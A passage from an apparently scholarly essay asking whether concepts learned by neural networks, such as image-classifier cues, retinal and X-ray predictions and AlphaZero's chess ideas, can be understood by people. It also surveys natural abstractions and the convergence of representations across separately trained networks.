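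Faint details can also mislead networks when nobody has altered the image. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 2,140 photographs, out of 50,000 in a standard test set, that an ordinary classifier got wrong and an adversarially trained one got right. Removing the finest detail corrected nearly a third of the ordinary classifier's mistakes on them. But when the fine detail was transplanted into other photographs, the classifier gave them the same wrong label only 0.17 per cent of the time. Trimming 2 per cent from the edges of the pictures removed 738 photographs from the list and added 873, and classifiers of different designs mostly had different lists. Any change would correct some of these photographs, because the study selected them for being wrong. Even so, the misleading details seem to depend more on the framing of the photograph and the design of the classifier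 than on stable features of the objects that people cannot see.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a different explanation of why the alterations look like noise. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Each feature then slightly activates the features it overlaps with. Suppose a "gibbon" feature overlaps with 50 unrelated features by 0.1 each. An adversary who raises each of the 50 by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the gibbon feature, as if there were a gibbon in the picture. The alteration would look like noise because it combines small amounts of 50 unrelated features.

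On this account, the mislabelled pictures were worth learning from because they contained mixtures of individually useful features. People might recognise each feature and find only the mixture strange. Gorton and Lewis support the account with experiments on small artificial networks that pack 100 features into 20 neurons. More superposition made these networks easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In a real classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training and had to measure superposition indirectly.

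The two explanations may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave similar small networks 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training made the networks discard all the faint ones and none of the strong ones, so they had fewer features to pack in. This clean split is due in large part to the design, which made the strong features 30 times larger than the faint ones, but it shows how a network can become harder to fool by discarding real information.

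### Seeing a pattern and understanding it

People can fail to use a pattern because they can't perceive it or because they can't understand it. Instruments can overcome a limit of perception. People can't see ultraviolet light, for example, but physicists understand it as well as they understand green light, and a camera with the right sensor shows where it falls. A limit of understanding would remain even if an instrument displayed the pattern perfectly. The child in Edward's chess example could see every piece on the board and still not understand why checkmate was unavoidable.

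Anyone can understand the rule for detecting the invented pattern of 1,000 colour values, which is to add up certain values and compare the total with a threshold. But nobody can apply the rule by eye or remember all 1,000 positions, so the pattern belongs to the third degree of inaccessibility, which covers concepts too complex to hold in mind without tools.

The patterns in real classifiers are probably less tidy, because a network combines pixel values in many steps rather than in one sum. Some may be closer to human perception than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are bound up with robust ones, and so may be more interpretable than adversarial alterations suggest. Buckner describes a study in which Zhou and Firestone showed people images that look like nonsense but that machines classify confidently. When people guessed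 which label a machine had chosen, they did well above chance for most of the images. The third degree therefore seems the most likely place for most non-robust patterns, though some may need only a name or a lesson. None of these experiments gives evidence of a pattern that people could not understand however much help they had.

### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

Neural networks have detected things in medical images that specialists did not know were visible. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) used a network to predict several facts about patients, including their sex, from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. For sex, the network had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97, which means that if a man and a woman are chosen at random,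 there is a 97% chance that the network gives the man the higher "male" score. Guessing would give 50%. Eye doctors, who look at these photographs every day, had no way of telling men from women in them.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated this result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then reached an AUC of 0.93. Their network correctly classified 86.5 per cent of patients from the original source and 78.6 per cent of patients from elsewhere, and it did worse when disease had affected the fovea, the small pit at the centre of sharp vision. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a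 mixed population of patients and reached an AUC of 0.80. So the difference between the sexes is real, but how well a network detects it depends a good deal on the patients and the photographs.

The network's designers supplied the labels "male" and "female", so it did not need a new concept of sex. People did not know which cues in the retina indicate sex, but researchers have since found some of them. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that combined features eye doctors could already measure, such as the colour around the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the shape of the disc and the paths of blood vessels. Women's retinas reflected more green and blue light, their discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. In young adults, a statistical formula based on these measurements reached an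 AUC of 0.78.

That is well below 0.97, but the two figures come from different groups of people, and Munk's network scored only 0.80 on the more varied patients in its own study. The real gap between the measurements and a network could be much smaller than 0.19. To find out, researchers would have to test both on the same photographs.

*Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) instead started by training a network to predict sex. The researchers then mapped the areas that most affected the network's answer and generated images that strongly activated parts of it. These suggested possible differences between men and women, which the researchers tested statistically. Men had a darker area around the optic disc and, in general, more prominent blood vessels. Both differences are easy to describe and look for, so this part of the cue seems to belong to the second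 degree, concepts that need teaching, along with the bumps on Biederman and Shiffrar's chicks. The researchers left open whether diagnosticians could learn to use these differences.

The rest of the cue is still unexplained. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in 2026, describes the features that networks use to predict sex as elusive, even after researchers have applied heat maps and measurements. Researchers would probably have found a single striking difference by now. The networks may be adding up many small clues, as in the top quark case. That would fit the partial success of the formula and put the rest of the cue in the third degree, although a few of the clues might be simple differences that nobody has thought to measure.

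### Recorded race in X-rays

The cue in X-rays has been harder to identify. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans. Specialists could not do this from the same images. The researchers tested several ordinary explanations. Body-mass index, for instance, differs on average between racial groups and affects how a chest X-ray looks. But body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while the networks scored between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients with a similar index. On mammograms, breast density alone gave 0.54, and a network gave 0.81. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* describes a later network that reached 0.95 on mammograms.

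*Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the X-ray study, reports that networks could still predict race after researchers cropped the images, corrupted them or added noise. So the cue does not depend on one spot or a delicate arrangement of pixels. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as brittle and therefore incomprehensible to people, but people miss this cue even though it is not especially brittle. Random noise is a milder test than changes deliberately chosen to do the most damage. Still, the result suggests that people can miss a pattern for reasons other than faintness. The pattern may be spread too thinly across the image, or people may never have had a reason to look for it.

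The cue need not be a biological fact about race, because racial categories are social and imprecise, and they correlate with where people live, which hospitals treat them and which illnesses they have. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex, but not race, from ultrasound videos of the heart at other hospitals. It suggests that the networks had predicted race indirectly, from known differences between the groups of patients. That explanation may not apply to X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues had controlled for several such differences. Even so, an objective learner would have little reason to adopt recorded race as a basic category, even if it used whatever produces the cue.

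Researchers can also use an image generator to make a classifier's cue visible. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes a method by Lang and colleagues that trains the generator alongside the classifier. The generator changes one visible attribute of an image at a time, and researchers keep the attributes that most affect the classifier's answer. Experts can then compare the versions of the image and suggest what changed. The method shows what affects the classifier but not what causes the difference between patients, so it meets only half of Buckner's demand for intervention.

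Generated images can be convincing enough to study. In *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* (2023), researchers generated retinal scans showing how an eye might look if the patient were older, younger or of the other sex. Five eye doctors tried to tell the generated scans from real ones and were right 77 per cent of the time on average. The two best relied partly on the background of the scans.

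Radiologists could study pairs of this kind, each showing two versions of one chest X-ray that a network assigns to different racial groups, and then try to predict the network's answers on new X-rays. If they succeeded, the cue would belong to the second degree. If they failed but a computer could reproduce the network's answers from a long list of familiar measurements, it would belong to the third. Researchers have run this kind of test with grandmasters and a chess program's concepts. Until someone runs one with radiologists and X-rays, the specialists' failure shows only that they couldn't see the cue without being taught.

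## Teaching grandmasters the concepts of a chess program

AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play chess and other board games, learned without human games or the kind of human-chosen labels used to train the networks in the medical studies. It started with the rules and improved by playing against itself until it could beat the best human players. If it has chess concepts that people lack, some of them should help people play better. Four of the world's strongest players have tried to learn a few.

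AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves and replies, then picks a move. The network's weights start out random, so AlphaZero plays nonsense at first. As it plays more games, training adjusts the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to the choices the search made and its estimates closer to how the games ended. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

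### Human concepts that nobody taught

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to look for familiar chess concepts in the network. The probes work like the readouts that Liu and colleagues used to detect forces and ellipses. One of the simplest concepts they tested was the bishop pair, which is 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded the network's activations on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They adjusted a weight for each activation until the weighted sum predicted the concept's value as well as possible. A penalty kept most weights at zero, so the probe was too simple to work out a complicated concept by itself. They then scored the probe on new positions.

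McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 concepts of their own and took others from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose designers had turned human ideas such as king safety into formulas. For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, but much better on the trained one. An earlier version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that a probe recovered Stockfish's overall score for a position with an R² above 0.75. The piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's estimates of a game's result settled close to those that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns.

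Other things AlphaZero learned depended on chance. In one famous opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starts. Two of the resulting networks gave one reply a probability of around 90 per cent, and the remaining two gave the other reply a similar probability.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses this information, so it establishes only one of the two conditions for a representation. A poor score is also hard to interpret. Stockfish's formula for threats weights each threat on the board by its seriousness, so a network could detect every threat and still score badly because it weights them differently.

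Sometimes a probe's errors reflect a real difference between two concepts rather than noise. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish has separate code that follows an exchange of pieces to its end, so its scoring formula can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network's concept of a good position probably has to take the capture into account.

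Like Liu's readouts, probes can find only concepts that researchers already have. McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that splits the activations into recurring patterns without starting from a list of concepts. They could interpret some of the patterns, but most of those in the network's later layers remained unexplained.

### Searching without a list

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people did not have. (They had released a first version of the work in 2023.) AlphaZero's search leaves a record of the line it preferred and the lines it rejected. If there is a reason for the preference, some quantity should be higher along the preferred line, or lower if the plan is to avoid something. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's activations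 that behaved like this:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t.

Here z⁺(t) lists the activations t moves into the preferred line, z⁻(t) lists those t moves into a rejected line, and v lists the direction's weights. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching activation and adding up the products. Suppose a network had only three neurons, with activations of 4, 1 and 2 after the first move of the preferred line and 1, 3 and 2 after the first move of a rejected one. A direction with all its weight on the first neuron would pass, because 4 is more than 1, but one with all its weight on the second would fail, because 1 is less than 3. Many directions can pass, so the method favours those with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, which leaves most weights at zero. It also uses rejected lines that branch off later in the sequence, so that a direction is less likely to pass by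 chance.

Schut and colleagues applied the method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo chess rating scale, enough to score about 61 per cent against the other on average. A concept that explained the difference in their choices was likely to be one that AlphaZero had learned late, and therefore complex.

Some of the resulting directions were familiar concepts, and others were useless outside a single position, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter kept concepts that another network could learn. For each concept, the researchers collected positions that satisfied its inequalities. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with its teacher's best move in fewer than 20 per cent of them. The researchers trained the student on some of the positions and tested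 it on the rest. It learned more from these positions than from random ones out of AlphaZero's games, which suggests that the positions had something in common. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

The second filter removed concepts that human games already contained. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network, then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first, so about 17 of every 1,000 directions survived both.

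This is a rough measure of novelty. A direction may be more typical of AlphaZero's games because grandmasters lack the concept, or because they rarely reach positions where it matters. As evidence that machine-only concepts exist, Schut and colleagues also report that in one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, about 5 per cent more than the 7,857 for human games. That difference may also be due to the positions reached in the games.

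### A bishop that moves twice

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster who tried it chose e3, a natural square from which the bishop helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. White seems to have wasted a move, because the bishop ends up where the grandmaster wanted it and Black has made an extra pawn move.

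But the pawn move weakens the defences of Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. On the usual scale a queen is worth 9 and the two pieces together are worth 6, so players learn to avoid this trade. With the pawn on h6, however, Black's king is so exposed that White is better off after the trade. If the pawn had not moved, White would be losing.

Players have long provoked weaknesses and occasionally sacrificed queens, but combining the two was surprising in a position where human principles recommend something simpler. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to give up a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues say it is not obvious what the two positions have in common. They suggest that the concept involves using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, but warn that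 this description may not capture it fully. A person can therefore understand each example without understanding the concept, which is whatever the two positions share in AlphaZero's network.

### The trial

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same ones. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, with no explanation in words and nothing to show which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and final tests at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

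All four grandmasters improved. Three went from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. On the concept with the wandering bishop, the score went from 0 to 2 out of 4.

Schut and colleagues report that the average gain per concept was statistically significant. A cruder test gives weaker evidence. If the lessons had no effect and each score that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 8 out of 10 changes would still be rises in about one in 18 such trials. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary.

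A bigger weakness is that the trial had no comparison group. When the researchers taught the student network, they checked that random positions from AlphaZero's games worked less well than the concept's own positions. They did no such check with the grandmasters. The players might have improved just as much after studying a dozen unrelated lines, by learning to expect quiet moves and strange sacrifices. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think players at this level are always looking for such moves. Testing some of the players on concepts they had not studied would help settle this.

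Even if the gain came from the concepts, it shows only that the grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves. They may have found them by calculation or through some idea of their own. Researchers could check whether the grandmasters had the same concept as AlphaZero by asking them to predict whether the concept applies to new positions, as in Kim and colleagues' test, and using the inequalities to mark their answers.

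*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess positions. It studies a different chess network, rated 2750 in ordinary chess, that plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. AlphaZero may not have this weakness, but if its concepts also depended on familiar arrangements, a grandmaster who understood why the pawn on h6 matters might have a more general concept than AlphaZero does.

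### When explanations make people worse

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that the strongest test of a machine's discovery is whether scientists who learn it can solve problems or design experiments that they could not before. This follows a standard set by Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, who called a learning system "ultra-strong" if it could teach people what it had learned and make them better at the task than they would become by studying the data on their own. The grandmaster trial did not include a comparison with people studying on their own, but experiments on a much easier game have.

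Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which nine territories lie on three islands and contain various resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. They disguised the game because trials with the ordinary version had shown no consistent effect, probably partly because many adults already played it well.

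A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these into words and pictures. In terms of noughts and crosses, a pair is two of your marks in a line whose third square is empty. You can win in two moves if your first move leaves your opponent with no pairs and you with two, because your opponent can block only one. You can win in three if your first move gives you exactly one pair and you can still use the two-move rule after your opponent has blocked it.

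Ai and colleagues conjectured that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window", which has two limits. An explanation will do harm if the rule comes from a larger space of possible rules than the learners can search. And it will bring no benefit if applying the rule takes at least as much mental work as solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. They calculate the size of the space as

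mⁿ × p^((1+j)n),

where n is the number of clauses in the rule, m is the number of templates that a clause can follow, p is the number of basic concepts available, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the Island Game, m is 4 and both p and j are 2. A rule with two clauses therefore comes from a space of 1,024 possibilities, and one with four clauses from a space of about a million. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion.

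The researchers recruited 90 people online and compared the 58 whose first scores were neither very high nor very low. Half practised on positions with the correct answers marked, and the other half also saw explanations. The people who saw explanations did better on two-move wins (p = 0.028). They did no better on one-move wins, where the rule saved no work. They did worse on three-move wins (p = 0.005), perhaps because they had learned only part of the rule. A second experiment had 13 students, too few to show a clear effect.

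These results fit the cognitive window but do not test it independently, because Ai and colleagues used strategy descriptions that participants wrote in the same experiments to estimate how many clauses people could handle. People can clearly understand how to win at noughts and crosses in three moves, so those who did worse had a bad lesson or too little time. The same could be true of the grandmasters on the two concepts where their scores fell.

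The order of lessons also matters. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background an efficient way to sort objects by weight. The method depends on merging two rows that are already in order. Everyone studied both merging and sorting, but people who learned merging first understood the material better than those who started with sorting. Some also rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller parts.

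The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time and could not ask AlphaZero anything. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would reply. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model, which would estimate what a player already understands and set puzzles slightly beyond it. A player comfortable with sacrifices but weak at slow manoeuvres would get different lessons from one with the opposite strengths. Top players might learn more of AlphaZero's concepts this way than they did in the trial.

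### The concepts that nobody tried to teach

Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that people could learn, so it made sense to filter for teachability. But the filter makes the 13 concepts in the trial a poor guide to AlphaZero's other concepts. Even if the grandmasters had mastered all 13, this would not show that people could learn most of AlphaZero's concepts, because the researchers had discarded 97.6 per cent of the candidates before any person saw them.

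Those candidates need not be alien concepts. Some were probably noise, or fitted only one position. Schut and colleagues link the 97.6 per cent to the rule that a student had to start with less than 20 per cent agreement, so the available students may often have already known the right moves. Other candidates may be concepts that AlphaZero uses but no student could learn from examples. Only this last group could contain alien concepts in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, and the trial gives no estimate of its size.

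The student's results are also uncertain evidence of what people can learn. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero. It has the same design as its teacher and can learn a pattern spread over thousands of activations, which no person could hold in mind. But a person might learn from one sentence what the student could not learn from a whole set of puzzles. The search also covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction and involve few neurons, so it would have missed any concept that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

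*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that a machine's strategy can enter human culture only if people can recognise that it is better, learn it from one another and pass it on. It contrasts AlphaZero, whose play has given people new intuitions, with the protein program AlphaFold, whose discoveries it calls unlearnable because they have not yet given people any. It would be more accurate to call these discoveries "not yet learned", as the case of the day-old chicks suggests.

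Researchers could learn more about the limits of human understanding from the discarded concepts than from the 13 they taught. They could suppress each discarded concept's direction in the network to see whether AlphaZero plays worse, then try several ways of teaching strong players the concepts that affect its play. If the players failed to learn a concept, that would still not prove that no human could, but it would be better evidence than any the trial could have produced.

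## Whether separately trained systems arrive at the same concepts

AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts came from a single program. If the world itself determines certain concepts, other learners should find them too, much as Williams expected scientists of different species to arrive at the same physics. An objective learner would then share many of our concepts, since it would be studying the same world. Learners converge when they arrive at the same concepts or representations. Some researchers have tried to prove when convergence must happen, and others have compared trained networks to see whether it does.

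### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment theory, thinks that in most systems very little of the detail affects anything far away, and that a good concept summarizes the part that does. For example, a steel gear contains an enormous number of atoms, each moving in its own way, but a second gear further along the machine responds only to the angle through which the first has turned.

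Chaos gives one physical reason to expect such summaries. If balls are bouncing around a frictionless box, a tiny uncertainty about one ball's direction grows with every collision, until nobody can predict where any ball will be. But collisions don't change the balls' total energy, so it remains useful for prediction long after measurements of their earlier positions and directions have stopped being useful.

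Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims: most physical systems have summaries much smaller than the systems themselves, people's ordinary concepts are such summaries, and a wide variety of minds will learn and use nearly the same summaries. The first and third claims could be true without the second, in which case machines would converge with one another but not with us.

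Human language gives the second claim some support. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, even though those examples fit countless possible meanings. They must have narrowed down the candidates before they heard the word. But babies have human brains like their parents', which could explain their good guesses as much as living in the same world does.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the hypothesis a mathematical core. A latent variable is something that a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Take two pieces of evidence, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation:

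P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

In words, once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. The other condition is redundancy:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂),

which means that you can work out Λ from either piece of evidence alone.

Suppose you toss a bent coin 2,000 times, not knowing that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Let X₁ be the first thousand results and X₂ the second. X₁ might contain 708 heads and X₂ 694. You could estimate the coin's bias from either half to within about three percentage points, so redundancy roughly holds. Mediation holds too, because the first half helps you predict the second only while you don't know the bias. Seeing 708 heads in the first half would then lead you to expect about 700 in the second, but if you already knew the bias was exactly 70 per cent, you would expect 700 whatever had happened in the first half.

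Other summaries of the tosses fail one condition or the other. Whether the coin favours heads can be worked out from either half, but this summary leaves out too much. A coin that favours heads might land heads 55 or 95 per cent of the time, so the first half would still help you guess the second. A complete list of the first thousand results contains too much, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second thousand. The bias contains exactly the information the two halves share. Since a thousand tosses can't determine it exactly, it is only an approximate natural latent. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from each half, but then each half is slightly more useful for predicting the other once you know the rounded value.

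Temperature plays the same role for the gas in a sealed container. You can measure it in any region of the gas. Once you know it, learning the exact motions of the molecules there gives you almost no further information about molecules farther away.

Many pairs of variables have no useful natural latent. A mother's height and her adult son's height are correlated, but they share no informative quantity that you could determine exactly from each height alone.

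### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who may explain the same evidence with completely different latent variables. Their theorem assumes that both learners divide the evidence into the same two parts, that they give the same probability to every combination of results, and that each learner's latent variable satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

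The proof has two directions. If Alice's latent is natural, both parts of the evidence reveal it. Bob's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so it must contain the information in Alice's. Conversely, if Alice has the guarantee, it must hold even when Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. He is allowed to do so because anyone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires.

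Small errors in the conditions lead only to small errors in the translation. Suppose Bob tracks a coin's exact bias, while Alice tracks only which side came up more often in a batch of 1,000 tosses. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing a second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. Wentworth and Lorell show that knowing the coin's exact bias, as Bob does, leaves no more than about 0.12 bits.

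With a machine in Alice's place and people in Bob's, the theorem applies only if people predict the evidence as well as the machine does. In that case, if the machine's concept is a natural latent, the variables people use to explain the evidence already contain the information in it. The theorem doesn't cover machines that predict better than we do, which are the most likely to have concepts we lack. It gives no guarantee about the retinal photographs, for example, because eye doctors could not predict from them what the network could.

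The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the function that translates our variables into the machine's may be. It could be as simple as adding an angle to a velocity, or it could take hundreds of pages to write down. A natural concept can also be too large for anyone to hold in mind. The genome that oaks share comes close to satisfying redundancy, because any oak contains most of what there is to know about it, but it is hundreds of millions of letters long.

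The learners also have to agree on how to divide the world into parts. This choice helps determine which concepts they find, much as the choice of properties determines which objects count as similar in the ugly duckling theorem. A learner that compared distant regions of a gas would find temperature, while one that compared a single molecule's positions from one instant to the next would find something else.

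### Where concepts might diverge

Six years before Wentworth announced his project, Kaj Sotala (2015) proposed in *Concept Safety* that each task and kind of data might have an optimal organisation, which people and machines would both tend to discover. In reply to a comment, Sotala added that this also assumes that the same organisation is best for living cells and digital computers, and that evolution has brought the human brain close to it. The second assumption is plausible for skills that evolved long ago, such as combining sight and touch, where people come close to the statistical ideal. Sotala expected the brain to be much further from the optimum in abstract mathematics, which is too recent for evolution to have adapted the brain to it.

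Sotala also worried that a machine could start with our concepts and outgrow them. For example, creatures in a flat world might draw a rectangle on the ground and forbid anyone to enter it. If one of them then discovered that space has a third dimension, their old concept of the rectangle would not settle whether its walls go up forever or it has a roof, because nobody had needed to decide that before.

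Almost exactly this problem once arose in American law. Landowners traditionally owned everything above their land to an indefinite height, which did no harm until aeroplanes were invented. The law then changed so that landowners could not forbid aircraft to fly over.

Some alignment researchers conclude from cases like these that a machine could learn human concepts from a huge collection of factual questions, answer them all correctly, and still not know how people would apply those concepts in a situation unlike any in the collection. The questions might include, for example, whether a diamond is on its pedestal. People revise their concepts in very strange situations, and how they revise them depends on what they value. No list of who owned which field in 1900 would have shown that people would come to care more about fast travel than about control of the sky.

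Wentworth answers that values affect which of the available concepts people adopt, but not which ones are available. Someone with no interest in the Earth's surface might never form the concept of a tree, but there is no continuous range of concepts that are almost "tree". On this view, the old rule about land was a bad definition of a good concept. One critic compared concepts to the palette of a program that has to reproduce a photograph in 100 colours. The palette shifts slightly with the angle of the photograph and with how the program measures error. Wentworth accepts such small shifts but expects the main groupings to remain.

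Even if the argument from values succeeds, it shows only that a machine might fail to apply some human concepts to new cases as we would. It is no reason to think that people couldn't understand the machine's own concepts.

Even among people, differences in tasks and tools produce unfamiliar concepts. Some traditional Pacific navigators steer between two islands by imagining a third island off to the side and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists at first thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it need not exist. The navigators had great difficulty with the bird's-eye view of a Western chart. Outsiders did come to understand the navigators' method with enough explanation, so it is one of the concepts that people can learn but need to be taught.

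The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a much wider gap. In 2022 he described AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects natural abstraction, and that this difference accounts for most of their disagreement about AI. Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky is right about natural abstraction at roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

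Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts to do with action, and the largest in concepts that depend on the mind's own workings. People call things "easy to understand" because understanding takes them effort. An AI with no equivalent of effort might instead sort problems by how well they yield to each of seven methods. An objective learner would mostly use purely predictive concepts, like that of an electron, so even on Yudkowsky's account it should be the kind of AI with most in common with us. We could probably understand the seven-way classification too, once someone had explained the methods.

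*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced AI will keep everyday concepts such as "dog", because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. But it argues that alien concepts are very likely in fundamental physics and mathematics. Since the ancient Greeks, people have replaced most of their physics but hardly changed their idea of a dog. Alien theoretical concepts are a more serious problem for a scientific learner, since it would work mainly with theoretical concepts. Students can learn the newer physics, but human physicists invented it, so it was never likely to be too hard for humans.

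Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, formalised proofs of several results from Wentworth's programme, but argued that some of its main claims lacked theoretical support and that the results did not address how a mind encodes its abstractions. They also doubted that the theoretical approach was a good way to find out whether different minds learn similar concepts. Wentworth largely accepted the point about missing support. He had assumed that the information shared between distant parts of a system would be compact, and agreed that this is arguably not true in general. The 2025 theorem doesn't fill these gaps, because a natural latent can be any size and a learner can store it in any form.

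### Comparing two networks

To compare two networks, experimenters give both the same inputs and check which inputs each network represents as similar. If one network processes pictures and the other text, they give the first pictures and the second the captions. They can't compare the networks neuron by neuron, because the networks may store the same information in different mixtures. For example, one network can store the pendulum's angle and velocity separately while the other stores their sum and difference.

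One method compares nearest neighbours in a vision network and a language network, using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, it lists the ten others with the most similar activations in the vision network, then does the same for the captions in the language network. If a picture of a husky and its caption share four of their ten neighbours, the picture scores 0.4. The networks' overall score is the average across all the pictures. Two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

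Other methods, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), are global. For each network, CKA builds a table of the similarities between its representations of every pair of inputs, then measures how closely the two tables match. Two networks could both place the husky nearest to a wolf but differ in how much further away they place a bus, so a high neighbour score doesn't guarantee a high global one.

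In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported that as vision models and language models grow larger, they measure the distances between inputs in increasingly similar ways. The researchers conjectured that pictures and text are different views of one world, and that networks trained on either will converge on similar representations of it. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we see are imperfect copies of an ideal reality.

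Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised network that learns which events occur together. Its measure of how similar two events *a* and *b* are approaches

log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

which compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance. If bowls appear in 10 per cent of scenes and spoons in 20 per cent, chance alone would put both in 2 per cent. If both in fact appear in 8 per cent, the ratio is 4 and the score is 2. A network that learned from photographs and another that learned from descriptions would arrive at the same score, provided that photographers and writers recorded bowls and spoons equally faithfully.

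*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related theorem for networks closer to those in practical use. If two kinds of data portray the same world, and the paired examples in each kind link the same states of that world, the networks' representations will be the same up to a rotation. A rotation changes the numbers in a representation but loses no information. Captions fall well short of this condition because they omit details such as the position of each leaf. The paper suggests that the theorem may help explain why language models match vision models only partly.

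### How much agreement is left after calibration

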